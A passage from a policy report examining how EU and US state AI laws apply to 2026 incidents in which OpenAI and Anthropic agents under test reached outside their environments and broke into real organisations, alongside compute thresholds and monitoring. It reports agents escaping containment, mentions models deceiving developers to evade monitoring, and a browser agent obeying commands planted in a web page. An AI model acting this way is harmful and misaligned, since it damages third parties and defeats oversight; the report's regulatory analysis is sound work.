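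Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin reported. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said its requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU.

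On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 6 December). The Commission had not found that either company broke the law.

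### The case that the research exemption applies

Lawyers who doubt that the Act covers the incidents can argue as follows:

1. The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on providers that place them on the EU market. Its definition of such a model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before that point.
2. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service.
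3. The agents were under test when they reached outside systems, and OpenAI never released its prototype.
4. The Act therefore imposed no duty on the companies in running these tests, however badly the tests went.

The argument is strong for OpenAI's prototype. Huxiu reaches a similar view by reading the Act's definitions of "model", "provider" and "placing on the market" together, and calls the result a structural loophole.

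The exemption is a weaker defence for models that were already on sale, because testing them is no longer testing "before" release. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face breach, and two of the three Claude models involved were Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5; only the third was an internal research model. Anthropic's defence would depend partly on whether each model was on the EU market when it was run, and the company did not give the date of each run. To rely on the exemption alone, the companies would have to show that it covers every run, including those with commercial models.

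The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials that a provider runs outside the laboratory to collect data. A test that accidentally reaches another company's database has entered the real world in the ordinary sense, but it does not fit that description well. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that it is unclear how the provision applies when a model escapes a test environment, and that lawmakers and lawyers were discussing whether to amend the Act.

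Testing is worth protecting because developers need to learn what a model can do before they release it, and some might test less if every accident exposed them to a fine. That is a reason to let companies run dangerous tests, but a much weaker reason to let them do so without secure containment. Exempt research must still comply with other laws. Huxiu observes that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed several crimes.

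### The case that the companies already owed a duty

People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument avoids the question of whether the prototype was on the market by starting from models that were:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic had models with systemic risk on the EU market, and had to assess and reduce the risks of those models.
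2. That duty covers a model's development and internal use as well as its sale.
3. Running a commercial model as a hacking agent, with its safeguards reduced, is a use of that model and creates risks of cyber offence and loss of control.
4. The companies did not assess or contain those risks properly.

The first premise should be easy to prove. For the second, the Commission can point to Article 55, which covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its release or use. Pistillo notes that the Code of Practice also requires signatories to assess risk "along the entire model lifecycle", and that its test of acceptable risk covers development and use as well as release. He distinguishes these duties, which apply to a covered model even before release, from the harder question of whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company.

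The third premise is harder to establish for OpenAI, because the breach involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the prototype. OpenAI mainly blamed the prototype, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would have to show either that GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the breach was itself a failure to manage that model's risks, or that OpenAI's duties extended to the prototype. If OpenAI built the prototype by training GPT-5.6 Sol further, its duties for Sol could cover both, because the Commission's guidelines count such training as work on the same model. If OpenAI trained the prototype from scratch, those duties probably would not cover it.

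On the fourth premise, the Commission would need evidence of poor risk management, since an accident can happen even after a careful assessment. The warnings in late May are the best evidence against OpenAI, because they suggest that it could have foreseen the breach. Anthropic recognised no comparable warning, but it acknowledged that checking for internet access before the tests and monitoring them in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. This may not help its defence, because a duty to manage risk also covers how a company runs its tests.

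Timing is also a problem for the Commission, because it gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, after the breaches. The companies might argue that it cannot fine them for earlier conduct. Its case would be simpler if it found that the same weaknesses continued after 2 August, or if either company failed to answer its requests properly.

The argument from existing duties is persuasive for models already on sale. But it does not cover a company that has never released a model with systemic risk, and it may not cover other companies' unreleased models, which are often the most capable.

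### Does everyday internal use bring a model under the Act?

Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, argues more broadly that the Act can cover AI a company uses internally. The Act applies when a provider puts an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". According to one of the Act's recitals, a provider that builds its own model into such a system has also placed the model on the market. On this reading, an American developer that gave staff in its Paris office a coding agent built on an unreleased model would owe the duties for both the system and the model.

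The best objection comes from the same recital, which excludes a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exclusion might cover an agent that sorts the company's travel expenses, but it is less likely to cover one that writes much of the software the company sells. The hardest case is an agent that helps to train a future model, because the product that depends on its work may not exist for another year.

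The Act also exempts models and systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow and does not cover research aimed at products. He finds a similar distinction in EU chemicals law, which reserves the term "scientific research" for work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model that researchers train only to study its inner workings would be exempt, but an agent that makes the company's commercial training runs more efficient would not. Pistillo accepts that size is an imperfect guide, since CERN's particle collider is enormous but plainly scientific.

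If his reading is right, a developer could still try to avoid the Act by withholding an internal model from its European staff. This would cause little disruption if those staff could use an older model instead. The developer might also have to keep the model's results out of Europe, because the Act covers systems abroad whose output is used in the EU. If an internal agent improved a product sold in Europe, it is unclear whether the improvement would count as "output" used there.

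Pistillo's reading would not by itself bring OpenAI's prototype under the Act. He accepts that Article 2(8) exempts testing before any deployment, internal or external. The Commission would need to show that OpenAI had already put the prototype to work in the EU or was using its output there, and that this work was more than scientific research.

### What American states require

California's SB 53 avoids most of this difficulty because it covers developers that train a model, even if they never release it. A large developer must explain in its risk framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

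Illinois has gone further by naming development as a trigger in its frontier AI law, SB 315, according to a Huxiu commentary. The commentary adds that the main disclosure duties in state laws still depend on deployment, so states control earlier stages indirectly, through assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits. Arnold and Llerena object that some states restrict what their agencies may share from these assessments. An Illinois agency might then learn of a national security threat and be unable to tell the officials best placed to respond.

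The states' rules on incident reports are much narrower. California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident by the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody reported any injury at Hugging Face. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

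Arnold and Llerena apply the fourth category to the Hugging Face breach one element at a time. The models got around their restrictions, but what was known in July did not show whether they had tried to hide it, so deception is uncertain. The test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the element concerning the test's purpose is arguably met. The catastrophe element is the hardest to meet, because the damage fell far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses the laws describe. They conclude that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the breach.

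Anthropic's incidents fit the definition even less well. Anthropic says the models mostly believed they were in a simulation and did not deliberately try to escape. An agent that breaks into a real company by mistake can do as much harm as one that deceives its developer, but only the deceptive agent could fall within the fourth category.

### What would these duties have revealed, and when?

The EU Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Its definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to people's health, rights or property.

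The table applies these deadlines to the 2026 incidents, assuming in each case that the duty covered the model.

| Duty | OpenAI's warnings in late May | Hugging Face breach | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU incident report, five days for a cybersecurity breach | Unclear, with no known serious harm | Five days after OpenAI learned of it | By 29 July, if the period began on 24 July |
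| California incident report, 15 days | Probably none | Arguably none | Probably none; otherwise by 8 August |
| California summary of internal-use risk, usually every three months | Possibly before the breach, if OpenAI had assessed them | In a later summary, if assessed | In a later summary, if assessed |

The required incident reports would have arrived only slightly sooner than the companies' public statements, if at all. If OpenAI learned on 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the breach, that its models were responsible, the EU deadline would have been 21 July, the day it told the public. Anthropic published its statement one day after its deadline would have passed. A legal duty to report would still have mattered if either company had preferred to say nothing, and it could have given regulators details that the public statements left out.

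Experts disagree about whether EU law required the Hugging Face breach to be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it did, but that future incidents may not be reportable. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the breach.

OpenAI's handling of two other incidents shows how much discretion remains over what to report. It filed an EU report after its agents took over a German wiki, although The Next Web found no theft or measurable harm. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems". The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

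Of these duties, only California's summary of internal-use risk might have brought the May warnings to a regulator before the July breach. A summary sent at the end of June could have mentioned models getting out of their test environment. But the law requires a summary of assessments the developer has made, and OpenAI did not act on the warnings at the time. Arnold and Llerena point out that without minimum standards for risk assessments, a reporting duty can reward companies for doing fewer or weaker ones. They propose that companies report unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone is harmed, with less detail and longer deadlines for minor cases.

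A duty to report known incidents could not have revealed Anthropic's three incidents in April, because Anthropic did not know about them until July. Finding them earlier would have required a duty to regularly check the company's own test records, which contained the evidence. This need not have been a heavy burden, since Anthropic found all three within two days of starting to look.

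## Are the rules causing AI activity to move, or is it moving for other reasons?

AI capability is probably moving below compute thresholds mostly because developers have found ways to build capable models with less compute, and most of this shift would probably have happened without the thresholds. Regulation seems to explain most cases in which companies delayed or withheld models in Europe, but the main obstacle was data protection law, not the AI Act. Both judgements rest on indirect evidence. There appears to be no published AI equivalent of the mortgage study that attributed about 60% of nonbank growth to regulation and 30% to technology.

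### The clustering test

If a compute threshold is making developers train smaller models, unusually many models should fall just below it. Developers should also change their behaviour around when the rule takes effect, or when they first expect it, and they should act differently in places with different rules.

The table shows the first of these signs in an invented set of 75 models, with the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Each band's upper limit is about 1.26 times its lower limit. An analyst gets the expected numbers by fitting a smooth curve to the bands well away from the threshold.

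| Training compute, in 10^24 FLOP (invented) | Expected models | Observed models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0–5.0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 5.0–6.3 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 6.3–7.9 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 7.9–10.0 | 11 | 18 | +7 |
| 10.0–12.6 | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| 12.6–15.8 | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| 15.8–20.0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

There are seven extra models just below the 10^25 threshold and seven missing just above it, which suggests that seven developers shrank their training runs to avoid the rule. If they had all found more efficient methods instead, the whole distribution would have shifted towards lower compute, with no jump at the threshold. An excess below the threshold with no gap above it would need another explanation, such as several companies building on the same open model.

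Nobody can run this test on public data. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below but could not rule out. Where developers disclosed too little, it inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error that size, a model that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP could appear anywhere from 4.1 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25, almost the full range of the table, and the pile of 18 would disappear. For example, the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which actually used 7.9 × 10^24.

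The data on newer models are worse. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that half the models in a widely used chart have no compute estimate, and that the estimates for others may be wrong by a factor of 30. Most of the models without estimates are frontier models. According to Stanford HAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest systems, so outsiders cannot calculate the compute directly.

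The companies know their own figures, and a few regulators have some of them. Even those figures would need careful interpretation. The European Commission's 30% allowance for error is wider than a band in the table, and a developer close to the threshold has a reason to choose the permitted estimation method that gives the lowest result. Reported figures could therefore cluster below the threshold even if the true figures did not.

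### Counts of large models

Public counts show no general move to keep models below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. About 20 models had passed it when *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* appeared in early 2025, and Epoch AI's count reached 33 within months. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A few developers could still be keeping models below the threshold without visibly changing these totals.

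The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Extending past trends, Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would be above it by the start of 2027. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including ones that had advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some with much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

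Avoidance is unlikely to explain why these frontier models fall below the legal threshold, though it would produce the same pattern. A developer trying to escape the rule would train right up to the threshold, and some of these models used far less compute. Since June, Anthropic has also recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, a change it expects to affect it more than most of its competitors. Besides, SB 53 covers any developer that has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than that. If so, keeping its other models below the threshold would exempt the company from little more than some release reports.

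McCandlish credits better algorithms. He has a reason to present Anthropic as efficient, but his account fits what outside researchers had already found at OpenAI.

### The commercial case for smaller training runs

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why this made business sense. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later training. New methods for training reasoning models then made later training so productive that a developer could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending on pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million, while spending on later training stays at $2 million.

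OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a larger model, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, while Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. OpenAI was also short of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI, at the start of 2025. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would have used around half of them for three months, when OpenAI also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

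Neither account mentions regulation, but this is only weak evidence that regulation played no part, because neither was meant to investigate that. The size of the saving is better evidence, since a company that can save $180 million on a training run will do so whether or not the compute counts under any law. The dates also suggest that regulation was not the cause. Developers adopted the new methods almost a year before the EU's duties for model providers began, and GPT-5 came out months before SB 53 took effect. But the AI Act was already law when developers adopted the methods, so some may have been preparing for it.

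Developers have commercial reasons, apart from the rules, to make models reason for longer. Epoch AI finds that when a model can solve a task by thinking longer, extra inference compute often seems more efficient than extra reinforcement learning. The main drawback is the added cost of every answer, but that cost is falling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research showing that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

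Capability also spreads through open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) found that closed models were better than open ones in each generation, but that open models roughly matched closed models from earlier periods. By late 2026 the best open models were only months behind. This gap would narrow if rules were slowing the leaders down, but also if open developers got better at distillation, so we can't tell the cause from the size of the gap alone.

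### Why is there no study like the one on mortgages?

The mortgage economists could compare counties where new rules weighed heavily on banks with counties where they did not. But an AI developer usually trains a model once and sells it around the world. If California's law changes how Anthropic trains Claude, customers in Texas get the changed model too, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with.

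*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) has the closest research design, but it addresses a different question, whether American state laws reduced candidates' use of AI-generated material. It compares candidates in a state after its law took effect with earlier candidates in the same state and with candidates elsewhere in the same year. This controls for fixed differences between states, such as political culture, and for changes that affect every state at once, such as better image generators. The method suits election campaigns because each candidate runs in one state under one set of rules. It could also suit decisions about where to release a product, which companies make country by country.

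### Models that companies kept out of Europe

The best evidence on releases is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the US. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU. The delays seldom kept Europeans from the best model available. The one exception in the EU was the web version of Claude 3 Opus, which arrived 71 days late, although developers there could use the model through its programming interface from the start.

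GovAI's researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection rules on training with personal data. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of compute or poor support for local languages. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. According to a press account (Markeviciute, 2026), however, the laws companies most commonly blame are the AI Act, data protection law and the Digital Markets Act, which sets competition rules for the largest platforms.

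Companies have reasons to blame regulators. When Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU in 2024, it cited uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) thought the connection was unclear and asked whether Apple had more strategic motives. In June 2026 Apple kept its new Siri AI off iPhones in the EU and said the Commission had accepted none of its proposals for complying with the same law, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026). Even if Apple's explanation is complete, the obstacle was a competition law, not a rule about AI risk.

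The difference in delays between the EU and the UK is more informative than what companies say. The EU and UK have broadly similar data protection laws, but GovAI describes EU regulators as more aggressive in enforcing them and slower to explain how they apply to language models. The higher rate of delay in the EU fits the pattern in leveraged lending, where banks responded once supervisors made clear what they would enforce. However, the EU also has many more languages to support, which could also explain some of the delay.

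The timing does not suggest that the AI Act was the cause. Its duties for model providers began in August 2025, yet in the first five months of 2026 the four companies delayed or withheld no publicly released model in either market. GovAI thinks American national security policy may now be the greater barrier, because US export controls led Anthropic to pull two models, Fable and Mythos. But the data end before August 2026, when the Commission could first enforce the Act's model rules, so if companies respond more to enforcement than to the rules themselves, any effect would have come later.

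A delayed release also differs from lending that moves to a nonbank, where the borrower still gets a loan but from a firm with a different supervisor or none. A European who cannot get the delayed model may use a rival's, download an open one or go without, and a count of delays does not show which of these happened.

### Where the banking comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison with shadow banking fails here because a government can make deposit insurance cheaper to keep banks inside the regulated system, but AI developers have no similar privilege. The EU lets companies prove compliance by following its Code of Practice, but this helps only companies that the AI Act already covers. Governments can still make access to their markets depend on compliance, which works on companies with customers there but hardly at all on someone who publishes a free model abroad.

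Banking also has a common unit. A $300,000 mortgage is the same amount of lending whoever makes it, so economists can calculate what share nonbanks hold. But nobody can say what share of AI capability lies outside the rules. Training compute measures an input, and the same amount produces more capability each year. AI companies have begun to publish another measure, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers use it, among other measurements, to set limits on their own progress. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems.

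AI has no close equivalent to the runs of 2007 and 2008, because a model does not stop working when people lose confidence in it. AI therefore lacks one source of sudden failure, but it also has nothing like the panic that drives money back to insured banks. In AI, as in shadow banking, supposedly separate things can still fail together. Mortgage securities fell in value at the same time, and agents built on one model can all have the same flaw.

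AI activity is harder to bring back under oversight than lending because models can be copied. Every new loan needs new money, which is why nonbanks made little headway with mortgages they could not sell. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, and a developer cannot recall weights it has published. The need for chips does limit AI activity, partly as the need for funding limits lending. Transformer cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute goes to running models for users, so a small company with a copy of an excellent model still could not serve a large market, but it could use the model for a few valuable or dangerous tasks.

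Shadow banking and AI are most alike in their links to supervised firms. Nonbank lenders borrow from banks, and many companies that build agents rent their models from developers the EU already covers. But banks had guaranteed their conduits, so the conduits' losses came back to them, whereas an AI developer supplies capability to the company that builds the agent, and the harm usually falls on someone else. The link in AI is also easier to break or hide. A lender to a nonbank has the loan on its books until the borrower repays it, but a company that downloads an open model needs no further dealings with its developer. Cursor did not at first disclose whose model it had used.

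### Would lighter rules bring the activity back?

A firm leaves the perimeter when the cost of compliance (C) exceeds the cost of switching (S) plus the value of the privileges it would lose (P). For an AI developer, S can be negative, because the alternative to a large training run may be cheaper. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would save $20 million a year by training a smaller model and letting it reason for longer, that compliance costs $5 million and that P is zero. The developer switches because 5 is greater than −20, and it would still switch if the government abolished the rule, because C would fall to zero, which is also greater than −20.

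Raising a compute threshold would therefore not persuade developers to go back to larger training runs. It could still be worthwhile for reasons unrelated to where capability is moving. Sacks, for example, argues that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden small developers and help their richer competitors. But a government that loosened its model rules to bring capability back under supervision would probably supervise less of it.

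By contrast, regulation seems to have caused most of the delays to European releases. GovAI finds that these delays became rarer over time and suggests that clearer guidance on data protection may be one reason, along with the companies' growing experience and commercial motives. Clearer rules could plausibly bring more products to Europe sooner. Weakening the AI Act would do little to speed up the release of a product that a company is holding back because of data protection or competition law.

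Technology could also reverse the movement without any change in the law. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that the shift to smaller training runs would last little more than a year, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon cost as much as pretraining. New data centres were also easing the shortage of chips. If the largest models grow again, a fixed threshold will cover more of them, and regulators could easily conclude, wrongly, that their rules had worked.

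## How can a regulator see what is happening outside its perimeter?

Financial regulators have measured nonbank finance around the world every year since 2011, including activity that none of them supervises. There seems to be no comparable official count of AI agents. The most detailed public survey covers only 30 products and found no public answer to more than half of its safety questions. Much of the data for a better count already exists, because companies that sell access to models meter every request to bill for it.

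### How the Financial Stability Board counts nonbank finance

In 2010 G20 leaders asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body of financial regulators, to watch for risks building up outside the banks. The FSB's latest report, *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025*, came out on 16 December 2025 and uses data from the end of 2024. It covers 29 jurisdictions with more than 90% of the world's output.

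The FSB first counts every financial firm that is not a bank, a central bank or a public institution, including insurers and pension funds. Most of the figures come from national accounts, which record the assets and debts of whole sectors, including unsupervised ones, so growth there still appears. The total was $256.8 trillion, or 51% of global financial assets, and it had grown by 9.4% in a year, twice as fast as bank assets (FSB, 2025).

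National authorities then pick out the firms whose activities could cause the same kind of trouble as banks. They sort firms by what they do, so a new type of firm can be counted without a new legal definition. They also ignore safeguards, so a fund that investors could rush to leave is included even if it can suspend withdrawals. The FSB accepts that this may overstate the danger. The total, which it calls the narrow measure, was $76.3 trillion.

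| Function | Typical firms | Assets, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling money that investors could rush to withdraw | Money market funds, bond funds | $58.1 trillion |
| Lending that depends on short-term funding | Finance companies | $6.1 trillion |
| Securities dealing that depends on short-term funding | Broker-dealers | $4.9 trillion |
| Insuring or guaranteeing credit | Mortgage insurers, financial guarantors | $0.1 trillion |
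| Turning loans into securities | Structured finance vehicles | $5.3 trillion |
| Not assigned to a function | Various | $1.7 trillion |

Finally, the FSB scores each group for weaknesses. For finance companies, three of the scores are:

leverage = liabilities ÷ equity

maturity mismatch = short-term liabilities ÷ short-term assets

liquidity mismatch = (financial assets − liquid assets + short-term liabilities) ÷ financial assets

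Suppose a finance company has $100 million of assets, $90 million of debts and $10 million of equity. It must repay $60 million within a year, but only $40 million of its assets fall due in that time, and it holds $20 million in cash or near-cash assets. Its leverage is 9, its maturity mismatch is 1.5 and its liquidity mismatch is 1.4. A liquidity mismatch above 1 means that a firm has more short-term debt than liquid assets. The median liquidity mismatch among broker-dealers rose from 1.26 in 2022 to 1.34 in 2024.

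That median is taken across countries, and each country reports one figure for all its broker-dealers, so a healthy average can hide a few fragile firms. A few countries now report how scores vary among their finance companies, and these data suggest that some of the companies have very high leverage. The $0.1 trillion for credit guarantees is probably the least reliable number in the table, because a guarantee often does not appear on the guarantor's balance sheet until someone calls on it. Only four jurisdictions report such commitments.

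### Why the count missed most private credit

Private credit is lending that investment funds and other nonbanks arrange directly with companies. The FSB asked national authorities how much there was, and they identified about $0.5 trillion. Estimates from commercial data range from about $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. The difference arose partly because some countries sent no figures. Those that did had no standard definition and often could not tell whether a fund had made a loan itself or bought it from a bank.

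Before private credit grew large, the FSB designed its narrow measure to find bank-like weaknesses. Even with better data, the measure would have left out most private credit lenders. Many private credit funds do not let investors withdraw on demand, and they typically borrow little and don't depend on short-term funding. But private credit has other weaknesses, including fragile borrowers, out-of-date valuations and debt at several levels of the same investment. A yearly count can therefore include a growing activity in its total but leave it out of the part that regulators examine closely.

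The FSB can add a category to its data collection once it knows what to ask for. It recently began collecting figures on lending by online nonbank platforms, and 13 jurisdictions reported $75.9 billion. But the FSB conceded in its March 2026 annual report that data on nonbanks' positions and leverage are poor, according to XBRL International's *FSB annual report flags data gaps as nonbank finance risk rises* (2026).

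### A regulator's list of its own gaps

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) uses a much cheaper method, a published list of problems at the edge of its remit. The March 2026 version has 29 entries. The FCA wants the perimeter changed in 15 of them, and the other 14 describe issues outside it. Most entries give the date when the issue first became public, so anyone can see how long it has gone unresolved. The oldest, on payments, dates from August 2017 and now mentions payments made by AI agents.

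The FCA's chief executive takes the list to a Treasury minister every year. At their fifth meeting, in April 2026, the minister agreed that the Treasury and the FCA should work together to understand how AI affects the perimeter. The record in HM Treasury (2026) contains no deadline.

This kind of review needs no cooperation from firms outside the perimeter, but it can list only what someone has already noticed, and it seldom shows how large a problem is. In some entries, the FCA admits that it lacks information. It has no data on how many claims management companies operate in Northern Ireland, and it generally cannot see the overseas firms that serve British clients under an exemption. The EU's AI Office could publish a similar list now, perhaps starting with companies that supply tools to agents and with agents that combine several companies' systems.

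### Asking the people who design new structures

Lawyers, auditors and consultants often learn of a new financial structure before any regulator does, because firms pay them to design or check it. *The Case for a Normatively Charged Approach to Regulating Shadow Banking* (Thiemann and Tröger, 2020) proposes that supervisors talk to these advisers regularly and ask who would bear the loss in a rare but severe crisis. If a bank would bear it, the supervisor should apply the rule that would cover the same risk on the bank's own books. The supervisor would not need to decide whether the innovation was good for society.

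The lawyers who drafted the guarantees for banks' conduits could have told supervisors that the banks still carried nearly all the risk. But information helps only if a regulator is willing to act on it, and US regulators already knew about conduits in 2004 and chose a low capital charge anyway.

Advisers also have reasons to keep quiet, since clients pay them and lawyers owe their clients confidentiality. A regulator can more easily ask them about patterns across many clients than about one client's plans. In AI, the equivalent advisers include law firms and the companies that test models for developers. Law firms already publish some of what they hear from clients.

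### A survey of 30 agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents that were on the market at the end of 2025, chosen from 95 candidates. Each agent had to work with limited supervision, pursue broad goals, use tools to change things and handle varied tasks. It also had to be available to the public without programming, and either be popular or come from a prominent or valuable company.

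The researchers searched public documents for answers to 45 questions about each of 30 agents, and found none for 227 of the 1,350 questions. Of the 240 questions about safety, 135 (56%) went unanswered, compared with 8% of all the others. Business agents had the highest share of unanswered safety questions (66%), followed by agents that operate a web browser (60%) and chat assistants (44%).

Only four of the 30 agents surveyed had a published safety assessment of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own frontier models. The survey found none from companies that build agents on other developers' models, and rules on models mostly don't cover those companies.

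A blank answer is evidence of poor disclosure, not of an unsafe product, because a company may test an agent and keep the results private. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments. The survey also leaves out agents that companies use internally, specialised agents such as those built only for legal work, and most products from small firms. The researchers did not test any agent's behaviour themselves.

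Almost all the agents in the survey depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. A regulator that could get data from the three developers of these models would learn something about most of the prominent agents, much as a bank supervisor can learn about funds by asking the banks that lend to them.

### Incident reports

An incident report can reveal a failure that no tester anticipated, but only if someone notices the harm, connects it to an AI system and reports it. At least two of the organisations that Claude models broke into in 2026 had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

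Outside researchers supply some of the missing information. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents. Security researchers found that the agent built into Comet, a browser from the search company Perplexity, would carry out commands written in the text of a malicious web page. Documented incidents were concentrated among browser agents. These agents read more untrusted material than most, but researchers may also have examined them more closely.

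A count of incidents is hard to interpret without a measure of use. Suppose agents perform 1 million tasks in one year and cause 10 reported incidents, then perform 10 million the next year and cause 30. The number of incidents has tripled, but the rate has fallen from 10 per million tasks to 3. Incident databases record the number of incidents, but only companies that run or supply agents have the usage data needed to calculate the rate.

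### Usage records

Developers and cloud platforms already record how much customers use their models. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock all measure the tokens in each request and link requests to an account. They can also separate the tokens a model uses for reasoning from those in its answer. A regulator with these totals could see how much computation goes into longer reasoning, which thresholds based on training compute don't measure.

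Token counts do not show what an agent did. An agent might use 5,000 tokens to compare restaurants or to empty a bank account. A regulator would learn more from reading the requests, but that would intrude on users' privacy, and Ansari notes that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. Providers also delete records. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep no data at all. An investigator who learned of an incident three months later might find no record of it.

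Usage records also leave out any model that a company downloads and runs on its own computers, and a customer can hide the scale of its work by spreading it over many accounts. A developer could give the regulator false figures. One partial remedy is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can certify which software it ran. The hardware exists, but none of the four providers offers this check to customers who use its models through the ordinary programming interface. Ansari judges that 15 of 20 possible ways to monitor or control inference are technically available today, but that none of the 20 is adequate against a company that runs the models itself and has the resources of a state.

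### Customer checks and chips

Cloud providers that rent out AI chips record how many each customer uses, for how long and with how much power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these billing records as the most immediately available way to monitor computation. Providers could also check who owns a customer's business and what it wants the chips for, as banks do when opening an account. Under one proposal, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at a set fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could avoid the warning by dividing its work among several providers, and a company with its own data centre would not appear in the records.

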